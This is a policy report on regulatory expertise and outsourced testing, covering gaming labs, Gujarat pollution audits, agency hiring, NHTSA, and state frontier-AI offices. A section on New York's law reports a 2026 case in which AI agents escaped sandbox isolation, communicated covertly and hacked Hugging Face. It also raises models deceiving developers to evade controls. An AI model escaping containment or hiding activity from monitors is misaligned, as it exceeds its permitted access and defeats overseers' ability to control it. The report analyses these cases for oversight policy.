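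The Board has meanwhile come to depend more on the private certificates. Under its guidelines since 2024, staff are to rely on them as far as possible, though they may still inspect a product or order a trial in a casino, according to JD Supra. Mike Dreitzer, who became chairman in 2025, changed the procedures to speed up approvals, and the equipment makers' association welcomed this. *New Nevada gaming board chairman knows the importance of getting technology OK'd* (The Nevada Independent, 2025) reported that he had been chief executive of a gaming equipment company and, earlier, an executive at BMM's American business. That background gives him useful knowledge of how laboratories work, but it may also incline him to trust them.

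### An experiment on who pays the auditor

The fine on GLI shows that a laboratory can get too close to a client, but one case can't establish how common this is. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

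In 1996, Gujarat's High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and measured their emissions. Each four-person audit team needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and had to renew its certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

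The plants chose and paid their own auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors could not have been taking all the samples. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them in the old system and changed the rules for the other 233:

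- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and earn a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

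Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, when 59% did, according to Ethical Systems' *Ameliorating Conflicts of Interest and Corruption in Auditing*. They also favoured numbers just inside the limit, which would attract less attention. In the control group, 73% of the auditors' particulate readings lay between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeated readings (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, the project's longer report).

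Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. The improvement also held within individual audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The firms evidently already knew how to measure pollution, so more training would not have fixed the problem.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treated group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The dirtiest plants cut the most, which makes sense because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

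The researchers also tested the alternative of sending in more government experts. Recently retired officials roughly doubled state inspections, from two to four a year per plant. The officials cited plants for more violations, but in the preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues suggest this is because an inspection is still several steps away from a penalty.

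The researchers changed several rules together in the experiment, so they can't say which one had the most effect, although they found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. The changes probably depended on each other. Randomly assigned auditors would still have had reason to skip samples if they were paid too little, and without surprise visits, plants would still have been free to offer bribes to better-paid auditors. Research money also paid for the central fund. A permanent scheme could charge the plants a fee, but it would need the legal power to collect it.

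### How much must the agency still know?

Set side by side, the arrangements answer the five questions like this:

| | US voting machines, 2026 | Nevada gaming machines | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test? | The EAC writes the guidelines and approves the plan | The state sets the technical standards | The state fixes what auditors measure | Same |
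| Who accredits the tester? | NIST assesses, the EAC decides | The Board | The regulator | Same |
| Who chooses and pays? | The maker | The maker | The plant | Researchers, from a central fund |
| Who sees the results? | The EAC and the maker | The Board and the maker | The regulator and the plant | Same |
| Who checks? | EAC staff review reports | State engineers review and inspect | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of readings |

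The American regulators use the same payment arrangement for testing that corrupted Gujarat's audits. Their laboratories may still be honest, because they have more at stake in their reputations than a small audit firm does, and officials read their reports. But nobody in these accounts has repeated a random sample of a voting or gaming laboratory's tests and published how often the results differ, so the public can't know how accurate the certificates are. This check would cost much less than testing everything again. If each reading had a 20% chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who faked ten would have only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of having none of them rechecked.

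In Gujarat, people outside the agency supplied the technical knowledge. The researchers worked out what an honest audit cost and how to score accuracy, and the engineering colleges knew how to take the samples. The plants cleaned up even though the regulator's own staff learned nothing new, which seems to support those advocates of outsourcing who would say an agency needs no experts if the incentives are right. But when the researchers leave, someone in the agency has to set the price, choose who does the rechecking and notice if those people become careless too.

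The voting and gaming cases show other jobs that a laboratory can't do for the agency. When a laboratory asks the EAC what a requirement means, someone there has to understand it well enough to answer. An agency must also judge the laboratories, either with its own assessor or with help from a body like NIST. It has to investigate failures that the tests missed and decide when the standard is out of date. This work takes a smaller staff than the laboratories have, and Nevada does it with fewer than 20 people. An agency with no such staff would be in the same position as the states that relied on CIBER, requiring a certificate without knowing what testing it was based on.

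How much expertise an agency needs of its own also depends on the test. Two competent people who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, so a regulator can learn a lot by repeating the test. Security testing is harder to check this way, because two laboratories can follow the same plan and miss the same flaw. Where no agreed test exists, the outsider in effect writes the standard. This happened when Nevada's motor vehicle department licensed outside certifiers for driverless cars in 2012, and it will be a risk for Illinois when it starts to require independent audits of large AI developers. An agency in that position needs its own experts more than a slot machine regulator does, because it has to judge whether the auditor is measuring the right things.

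## How do agencies hire, borrow and keep experts?

An agency that relies on outside laboratories still needs some experts of its own, and governments find them hard to hire, especially in AI. In May 2023, Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told a Senate committee that getting technical talent into the federal workforce was "the single biggest obstacle" to effective regulation, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

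### What stands in the way of hiring

The highest salary on the standard federal pay scale was about $197,000 in 2026, and only senior specialists in the more expensive cities earned that much. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI advertised research jobs with salaries from about $300,000 to over $500,000, plus company shares. Congress has let a few agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, pay more than the standard scale, but most have to use it.

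Federal hiring is also slow. It took about 100 days on average in the early 2020s, against a target of 80, and a candidate with an offer from a company may not wait that long. Agencies can hire scientists and engineers faster through "direct hire", which skips some of the usual competition between applicants.

Conflict-of-interest rules bar officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. An AI researcher who still holds shares in a former employer has to sell them or stay out of that company's cases, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Keeping a researcher off one company's cases is a bigger loss for an AI office than for most agencies, because the office may oversee only five or six companies.

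Specialists who do join often have to become managers to be promoted. That was one reason the FAA had so few experienced systems engineers by 1993.

### How Britain recruited AI researchers

The UK government worked around several of these obstacles when it created what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models but can't approve or ban them. In June 2023 the government put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of a new taskforce with an initial £100 million. Hogarth reported that September that the responsible department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. The taskforce became an institute in November 2023. It had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and more than 100 by 2025.

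The institute recruited experts partly through higher pay. Its job advertisements offered from £65,000 for junior researchers to £145,000 for the most senior. Salaries on the civil service scale alone would have been about half as much, so the institute added a "technical talent allowance". Even so, £145,000 was worth roughly $190,000, well below what the American companies were advertising.

The institute could also offer work that few other employers had, such as testing companies' models before release. Well-known scientists joined early, including Yarin Gal from Oxford and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and this made the institute more attractive to other researchers. In 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, where many candidates already lived.

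The early progress reports counted the people who joined but gave no turnover rate, which matters just as much. An institute with 100 technical staff has to replace 25 a year if they stay four years on average, and 50 a year if they stay two. At the higher rate, up to half of the staff will have joined within the past year.

Other agencies can copy only some of this. A motor vehicle department could add an allowance to its engineers' pay if the legislature agreed, but it couldn't offer them early access to unreleased AI models.

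### Borrowing people under a 1970 law

American agencies can also borrow experts. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies take in employees of certain other organisations for a limited time, and send their own employees out. This is a form of secondment. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guide from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, explains the rules for people coming in:

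- They must work for a state, local or tribal government, a university, a federally funded research centre or an eligible nonprofit, and must have held a career job there for at least 90 days.
- An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. It can be full-time, part-time or occasional.
- The agency and the home organisation negotiate who pays. The agency may cover all, some or none of the cost.
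- Federal ethics law applies. Borrowed experts may not take part in any matter in which they, their families or their home organisations have a financial interest, and may not disclose confidential information.
- They are expected to go home afterwards. The guide tells agencies not to offer them permanent jobs.

At the 2023 hearing, Lynne Parker, a former White House AI official, recommended the Act as a quick way to bring people from industry and academia into government. The Act covers academics but not employees of commercial AI companies.

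The fullest audit of the Act is *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) by GAO, the congressional auditor that examined the FAA in 1993. It covers the Departments of Defense and Energy, NASA and the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing. GAO reviewed 53 agreements and interviewed officials about the five years to 2020.

Officials liked borrowing experts because it was quicker than ordinary hiring and let professors take on a large federal project without giving up tenure. One borrowed expert managed AI programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, where officials credited the project with major advances in voice recognition. A professor advised the Army Corps of Engineers on camouflage only when needed.

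The Act also lets an agency bring in an expert who earns more than the agency's own staff, because the home organisation keeps paying the expert's normal salary and the agency reimburses it. NASA and GSA set no limit on the salary they would reimburse. DARPA's limit was $181,500 in 2020, but it exceeded this in 2 of the 11 agreements that GAO reviewed, to match what the experts already earned.

Yet all four agencies used the Act rarely. Fewer than 100 people a year started an assignment at each of them, and borrowed experts made up less than 1% of each agency's civilian workforce. GAO had chosen these agencies because they seemed likely to be frequent users. Officials gave several reasons:

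- Many managers did not know the Act existed.
- Home organisations did not want to lose people for years. Neither did the agencies, which sent out fewer than ten people a year in almost every case.
- Some candidates for the Energy Department declined because of the rules on what they could do afterwards. A former official may not, for example, represent a company before the government in a case that the official worked on.
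- Sharing costs could put universities off. NASA required them to pay at least 10% from 2008, found that most had no money for it, and dropped the rule in 2010. The Energy Department asked for 15%, and seven of the nine home organisations in GAO's sample paid it, which saved the department about $33,000 each time.

The agencies mostly found people through existing contacts. This is quick, but it works much better for NASA than for an agency with no specialists, which may not know whom to ask.

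GAO also found that none of the four agencies gave borrowed experts the formal performance reviews that permanent staff receive, although each expert had a supervisor. OPM's central records showed fewer assignments than the agencies themselves reported, so nobody knew how often the government used the Act. In 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general had found that the agency couldn't accurately count its own assignments. GAO recommended that OPM collect complete figures, but OPM disagreed.

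### Universities, companies and the revolving door

A company's engineer knows how current products are built and where they tend to fail, while a professor's knowledge of both may be several years out of date. But conflict-of-interest rules would keep the engineer off the employer's own cases, and rival companies would object to showing their secrets to a competitor's employee. An office that oversees five AI developers and borrows an engineer from one of them might therefore get little help with cases, and the engineer would be more useful for training staff or drafting general guidance.

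University experts usually have weaker ties to the regulated firms, but they may still have some. Many professors consult for companies, and OPM's rules let an agency count certain consulting income as part of the academic salary it reimburses. An agency should ask who else has been paying a professor.

People also move from agencies to industry, and the evidence on how this affects their decisions is mixed. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who handled accounting cases between 1990 and 2007. They reported in 2015 that the prospect of a private job was mostly associated with tougher enforcement, although some lawyers based in Washington showed the opposite pattern. One possible explanation for the tougher enforcement is that law firms want to hire people who have won hard cases. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by von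 Knebel for the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes similar findings and adds that the hope of a job in industry can encourage regulators to acquire expertise.

Other studies found favouritism. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann reported in 2018 that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Von Knebel also cites evidence that commissioners who went on to industry jobs became more supportive of the industry in their last year in office.

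These results may be consistent, because a trial lawyer shows skill by beating companies in public, while a patent examiner decides, mostly unobserved, whether to give one company what it wants. An official who privately judges an AI developer's safety documents is more like the examiner. If so, a second reviewer and published reasons would protect the agency better than the official's concern for their reputation. A "cooling-off" period, during which former officials can't work for firms they regulated, also reduces the temptation to favor a future employer, but von Knebel notes that it makes government jobs less attractive to the people agencies most need.

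The other risk of borrowing is that the knowledge leaves with the person. California's DMV got engineering advice from PATH, the Berkeley research programme, but did not gain specialists of its own. An assignment under the Act also ends automatically if the expert leaves the home employer. Florida's hurricane panel similarly lost five members for a reason unrelated to its work.

An agency can keep some of the knowledge by pairing each borrowed expert with a permanent employee and having them write down how they reached their decisions, as the FAA did when it turned years of notices into one order on software review. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act doesn't require this. OPM requires each agreement to state how the borrowed person will use any new skills after the assignment, but not what the agency's own staff should learn. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a team at GSA that regularly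 uses the Act to bring in specialists, wrote down its own practice in the *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Toolkit* (2024).

### When NHTSA borrowed NASA's engineers

One agency can also borrow experts from another. NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety agency, did this in 2010, after drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated without warning. Toyota recalled nearly 8 million vehicles in the United States because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal could stick, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Many people suspected the electronics instead. In older cars a mechanical linkage connected the pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine, but Toyota replaced the linkage with sensors, a computer and a motor, starting with the 2002 Camry.

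NHTSA had decided against a deeper investigation of the electronics and could not convince the public that it was right. It therefore asked a team from NASA's Engineering and Safety Center to look for faults. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes what the team did:

1. It studied owners' complaints. NHTSA had received 426,911 about all makes from 2000 to 2010, and 9,698 of these concerned unintended acceleration, including 3,054 about Toyota's vehicles. Reports were rare, at about one for every 1.4 billion miles, and rose after news coverage.
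2. It had full access to the design, and searched more than 280,000 lines of software for any path that could open the throttle by itself.
3. It tested simulated faults on a bench and on six cars bought from people who had complained.
4. It exposed the six cars to electromagnetic interference well above the levels used in certification. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none accelerated.

The team identified two ways the electronics could, in theory, open the throttle wide without leaving an error code. One was a software fault in the main processor that the backup processor failed to detect, but the team found no path in the code that would cause it. The other required two separate electrical faults in the pedal sensors, each within a narrow range and in the right order.

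The team did find one of the two faults in the second case. In a pedal from a customer's car, a "tin whisker", a hair-like crystal that can grow on tin surfaces, had caused a short circuit between the sensors' outputs. To judge whether double faults were happening on the road, the engineers looked at repair records. Most single faults leave an error code, so if hidden double faults were causing accelerations, the warranty data should have contained many more detected faults than it did. This is a clever way for an agency to reason about an event it can't observe, but it assumes that the hidden faults have the same causes as the detected ones.

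The report concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large accelerations, but that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". The team never found a car that repeatedly accelerated by itself, so it could not study the fault directly. Toyota's own tests were also unlikely to settle the question. The company reported 35 million miles of system testing. Even if faulty electronics had caused every reported event, at one per 1.4 billion miles, the chance of seeing one in those tests would have been only about 2.5%.

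Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood was much less careful and announced that "the verdict is in". Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that had worked for lawyers suing Toyota, complained that NHTSA had made it very difficult for independent experts to see how the two agencies had reached their conclusions. In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota responsible for a fatal Camry crash after a software expert testified that flaws in the throttle code could cause unintended acceleration. The jury's verdict shows that the investigation had not ended the dispute, though it doesn't prove a software fault.

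### What the National Academies concluded

NHTSA had also commissioned a review of its own abilities from the National Research Council, part of the National Academies. The 2012 report by a 16-member committee, *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, concluded that NHTSA was justified in closing the Toyota investigation. But the committee found it "troubling" that the agency could not answer questions about electronics convincingly and had needed so much help from NASA, because an electronic throttle was simple compared with the systems that carmakers were developing.

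The committee did not think NHTSA could hire every kind of specialist it might need. It recommended a standing panel of outside experts on software, electronics and human behaviour, and a thorough review of the skills and tools NHTSA's defect investigators would need. It also urged the agency to take part in writing industry standards, partly so its engineers would learn how carmakers work. NHTSA would still have to know enough to notice a problem, judge a proposed repair, and decide when to call for help.

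The National Research Council also compared NHTSA with the FAA, which needs a large staff to approve aircraft designs. In 2012, the council saw no reason to regulate ordinary cars that way, but thought autonomous vehicles might one day justify it.

### Why would an official bother to learn?

The committee's advice assumed that NHTSA's staff would study a difficult new subject. Sean Gailmard and John Patty's *Slackers and Zealots* models when officials do this. In the model, some officials care about policy and others care only about their pay and effort. Learning takes effort, doesn't affect an official's salary, and produces expertise that is useful only inside government. Each official decides whether to learn and whether to stay in the job, and the legislature decides how much discretion officials have to choose policy.

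An official who doesn't care about policy gains nothing from learning. One who does care can gain from it, because expertise combined with discretion leads to better decisions, as that official sees them. Suppose that learning how driverless cars fail costs such an official 10 units of effort and then yields 4 units a year in better decisions. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

| Years the official expects to use the knowledge | Total yield | Yield minus cost |
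|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −6 |
| 2 | 8 | −2 |
| 3 | 12 | +2 |
| 5 | 20 | +10 |

Learning a new field is worthwhile only for someone who expects to use the knowledge for at least three years, so agencies should fill two-year assignments with people who already know the field. These borrowed experts can also make learning easier for others. If good teaching cut the effort of learning by 40%, a permanent employee would recoup that effort within two years.

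Job security also affects the result. Suppose the official is certain to keep the job for the first year, then has the same chance of losing it each year. With a 10% chance, the expected total yield is 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40. With a 40% chance it is 10, which only breaks even. Discretion matters too. If managers overrule the official half the time, the yield falls to 2 a year, and even five secure years only break even. When FAA managers overruled their own specialists on the 737 MAX, they therefore also weakened the incentive to become one.

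Gailmard and Patty conclude that secure jobs and control over policy help produce an expert agency, but that the officials who learn and stay are those with strong views about policy. A legislature therefore can't expect its experts to be neutral. Engineers who spend years studying car crashes, for example, may well want stricter rules than legislators do.

The assumption that expertise is useful only inside government holds fairly well for knowledge of how to get a rule through a federal agency, but it fails for AI, where a trained official could earn far more at a company. Training AI staff gives them a reason to leave as well as a reason to stay, so an agency needs to offer something companies can't, as the British institute did by giving staff access to models from several rival developers.

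### What NHTSA built and lost

NHTSA started research on the safety of vehicle electronics after the committee's report, but its investigators remained short of resources. In 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that they were missing their own deadlines, and NHTSA wanted 26 more people for their office, according to Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023). By 2022 the agency had also issued six of the 22 rules that Congress ordered between 2012 and 2015, and all six were late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process*.

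A 2021 infrastructure law gave NHTSA more money, and the agency grew from about 600 people to about 800. NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024) attributes 37 final rules in three years partly to the extra resources. NHTSA had an interest in crediting the added resources, but the faster pace fits that explanation.

NHTSA's growth included a team to oversee automated driving. The team had only about seven people, several of them new to the federal government, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency*, which relayed reporting by The Washington Post. New federal employees serve a probationary period during which the government can dismiss them more easily. In February 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, led by Elon Musk, was pushing agencies to remove probationary employees. NHTSA, which was investigating Musk's car company Tesla at the time,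 laid off 4% of its staff, according to Laing (2025), *U.S. auto safety agency that's probing Tesla cuts 4% of staff*.

The cut was only 4%, but it fell heavily on the newest skills. One of the dismissed engineers told The Post that very few people in the federal government could properly assess the safety case for Tesla's vehicles, and that the number was now "almost nonexistent". Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, later said that the automation office had just four people at one point. Any cut that starts with the most recent hires will remove expertise in new technology first, because agencies recruited those experts most recently.

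Many more people left afterwards. NHTSA's staff fell 30%, from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). In its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*, NHTSA requests the equivalent of 544 full-time staff, compared with 782 in fiscal 2025. If the remaining staff expected losses of 30% every year, the expected yield from learning in the example above would be about 13 units for the 10 units put in. If managers also overruled a quarter of their decisions, there would be no net gain.

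These cuts left NHTSA slightly smaller than it was before the growth, but its work has not shrunk. The administration wants to remove rules that get in the way of driverless cars, but someone still has to work out which rules protect people when there is no driver. The 2027 budget gives this job to the Office of Automation Safety, while other staff run a faster process for exempting unusual vehicles from the standards. The administration was also preparing new safety requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

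States depend on NHTSA's engineers too. NHTSA, not the state's DMV, worked out what caused Pony.ai's 2021 crash in California. With fewer people at NHTSA who can do that work, a state may have to wait longer for an explanation or hire its own engineer.

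## Which agencies now hold AI duties, and what expertise do they have?

A state motor vehicle department can ask NHTSA's engineers why a driverless car crashed, but the states that have begun to oversee frontier AI developers have no federal agency with a similar duty to turn to. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups their requirements under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds much the same priorities in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts and in international approaches.

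The laws resemble one another far more than the bodies that carry them out:

| Body | Job | Expertise it is known to have |
|---|---|---|
| DIGIT, an office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Registers developers, receives their reports, writes rules | A technology lawyer as deputy director, helped by the department's existing staff |
| ASSET, a unit under New York's attorney general | Sues developers | A lawyer in charge, with hiring under way |
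| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports and risk summaries | A cybersecurity centre |
| California's Government Operations Agency | Sets criteria for private bodies that will check AI models | Advice from four outside experts |
| New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | Enforces a law on hiring algorithms | General inspectors, who can consult the city's technology office |
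| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests models by agreement with developers | Researchers inside the federal standards agency |
| EU AI Office | Enforces EU rules on general-purpose models | More than 125 staff in 2025, including technologists, lawyers and economists |

### What New York's office can and can't do

The Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) office administers New York's RAISE Act. Governor Hochul proposed the office in January 2026, and the industry group Tech:NYC (2026) welcomed the proposal the same day.

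Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the office. They must also send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office does not have to review those reports. From January 2028, the office must send the governor and legislature a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents and any changes to the law that it recommends.

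The Act gives DIGIT no express power to visit a developer, run its own tests or demand the data behind a summary. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish. They must keep the full versions for five years, but the Act does not require them to show DIGIT those versions. Florida's hurricane auditors can read a modeller's code and order a test and watch it run, whereas a DIGIT official with the same skills would have only the company's summary to read.

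DIGIT could partly make up for this by writing rules. The Act lets it consider further reporting requirements, including post-incident information, plans for sharing protocols, and delivery of safety frameworks directly to the office. The law firm Davis Polk points out that California's law gives no regulator similar rulemaking power. Of the possible requirements, post-incident information looks the most valuable, because an investigator needs a record of what the model did and a developer's short description can leave that out. It is less clear whether DIGIT could require raw test results, and a developer might well contest such a rule.

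### Would last summer's hacking incident count?

An incident from July 2026, recounted by Narayan, gives some idea of the judgements DIGIT will face. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, and had switched off the safeguards that would normally block such work. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, got access to the internet and together hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

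California's law did not cover the incident, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, who wrote that law, called the omission a mistake. New York's reporting criteria are essentially the same, apart from the deadline, so it is worth going through them:

| Type of critical safety incident in New York | Does the July incident fit? |
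|---|---|
| Someone gets at a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without permission, and a person dies or is hurt | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Apparently far too small |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

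Anyone can recognise injuries or a billion dollars in damage, but only after the harm has happened. Only the last type can serve as a warning, and recognising it requires an engineer. In the OpenAI case, someone would have to read the agents' logs to determine whether they hid their communication from OpenAI's monitoring or used a channel that nobody had thought to close. The developer will have read those logs before anyone at DIGIT does. There is also a legal question. OpenAI designed the test to provoke hacking, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether escaping from the test counts as behaviour it was "designed to elicit".

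New York's original bill also covered some events that only raised the risk of serious harm, such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request, and it sent the reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Alston & Bird. An office with few specialists would struggle to pick out the serious reports from the many trivial ones that such a broad definition would produce. But the narrower text may leave DIGIT with almost no incident reports until something terrible happens. Its quarterly risk summaries could then become more useful than the incident reports.

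### Who works at DIGIT, and who pays

Marc Gilman, the deputy director and first full-time hire, used to run compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham's law school, according to Spangler. Gilman was appointed on September 21, just over three months before the law takes effect. Department of Financial Services staff who know about technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, along with the state's information technology office and homeland security division. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported that more full-time staff would join in the following weeks and months. The announcement it covered gave no headcount or budget for the office.

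New York's Department of Financial Services already has some relevant expertise. Since 2022 it has hired its first chief technology officer and first chief risk officer and set up its first data governance office, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Financial Services Regulator Launches New Platform, Boosts Staffing* (2025). In testimony to the New York State Assembly, one senior official described earlier work on data governance and AI at the Federal Reserve. The department has also issued guidance on how insurers may use AI in underwriting.

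That background should help with some of the new work. An examiner who has checked how banks keep out intruders can ask sensible questions about how an AI company protects its model weights, but is much less prepared to judge whether a test for bioweapons knowledge would have caught a dangerous model. As far as the public record shows, DIGIT has no expertise in assessing such dangers, which are what make frontier AI unusual.

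Money should not be the main obstacle, since large developers pay all the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. To use invented numbers, if DIGIT hired 15 specialists at a full cost of $300,000 a year each, and six developers split the $4.5 million equally, each would pay $750,000 a year. That is 0.15% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the larger ones. Unlike a testing laboratory's customers, the developers can't bargain by threatening to take their business elsewhere. The Act does not specify how to calculate the "pro rata" shares, so DIGIT may need a rule for that.

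Hiring experts is harder than funding their salaries. The Act raises money for salaries but doesn't set special pay rates, and Britain's AI institute needed a pay allowance to recruit researchers.

By December 2026, DIGIT had done the parts of its job that a financial regulator knows well. It opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers must register by January 1. Developers did not yet have to send it incident reports or risk summaries, so nobody can tell how well it will interpret them.

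### The attorney general's unit

Attorney General Letitia James enforces the RAISE Act's heavier penalties. On November 17 she announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET. It will lead enforcement of the Act, lend technical expertise to the office's other investigations and draft policy proposals, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit's head, Cristy Phillips, was special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. The unit was still hiring in November.

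ASSET will also enforce laws on chatbots that talk to suicidal users, chatbot features that could harm children, and intimate images made with AI. Those cases involve identifiable victims and will probably be more numerous. A unit with a few technical staff could easily spend most of its time on them.

The attorney general may sue a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the RAISE Act assigns no one to check whether it has. DIGIT sees incident reports and summaries, and must consider passing them to the attorney general's office. Any other evidence has to come from published documents or employees. In September, James's office issued an alert about a portal for tech workers who know of dangerous AI development. New York is relying on people in the same position as the Boeing engineers who worried about the 737 MAX software. Yet Davis Polk notes that the Act, unlike California's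 law, has no whistleblower protections.

Both offices could also lose their AI duties if the federal government overrides state AI laws. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's standard as in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Engineers considering a job at DIGIT therefore have to weigh the risk that it won't exist in three years.

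### Sharing reports with other states

New York law seems to allow Narayan's proposal that states share safety reports through financial regulators' existing platform. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT send incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and exempts what it sends from New York's public-records law. With the platform, each state would not need to build its own secure channel, and DIGIT is in one of the few New York departments that would already know how to use it.

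The exchange between states might be mostly one-way. California's law, as reproduced by CounselStack, lets officials pass reports to the state's legislature, its governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". It doesn't list other states, though a broad reading of "appropriate state agencies" might include them.

Narayan's platform would also share less than insurance regulators do. It would carry developers' own reports, whereas the NAIC's database holds specialists' reviews of pricing models. States without engineers would not understand an incident report any better by sharing it. The proposal would be much more useful if DIGIT, or whichever state first hires qualified staff, attached its own assessment to each report.

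### California: emergency officials and private verifiers

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page hosts the portal for submitting incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use. In August, the governor announced an expanded role for the centre as the state's hub for information on cyber threats (Governor of California, 2026).

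Staff at an emergency office are used to urgent reports and know how to alert police, hospitals and utilities, so it makes sense to send them news of an emergency, but it is strange to send them a quarterly summary of what a research model might do. A developer in California can set its own reasonable schedule for these summaries by notifying the office in writing, whereas New York's office has to agree. SB 53 requires the emergency office to publish yearly summaries of incidents starting in January 2027, so by December 2026 there was no public record of how many incident reports it had received or how it had assessed them.

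After the July hack and other incidents, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September to bring in outside expertise. SB 813 lets the state certify "independent verification organisations", private bodies with the technical skill to review AI models for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated September 18, gives the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027 to publish its criteria for the verifiers and until December 1, 2027 to finish the next stage of the registry.

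The order also gave the agency about eight weeks to recommend changes to the law. The recommendations had to cover whether verifiers should work on site in developers' laboratories, whether they should check the frameworks and risk assessments, whether to require a "kill switch" that can shut a model down, and how to include loss-of-control incidents in the reporting duty. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the kill switch revived part of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

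The recommendations, released on November 18 and summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), go well beyond SB 53. Under them, the state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to design its successors. None of this was law in December 2026.

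Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on the report as outsiders. They know a great deal about governing technology, and Reich advised the federal AI Safety Institute, so they were well suited to advising on recommendations. Their work ended with the report, but the Government Operations Agency, which looks after the state's own administration, must now decide which verifiers are competent. When the federal Election Assistance Commission had to make the same decision about voting-machine laboratories, its own assessor found that one of them, CIBER, was relying on the makers' test plans. California needs to find someone by May who could notice the same problem in an AI verifier.

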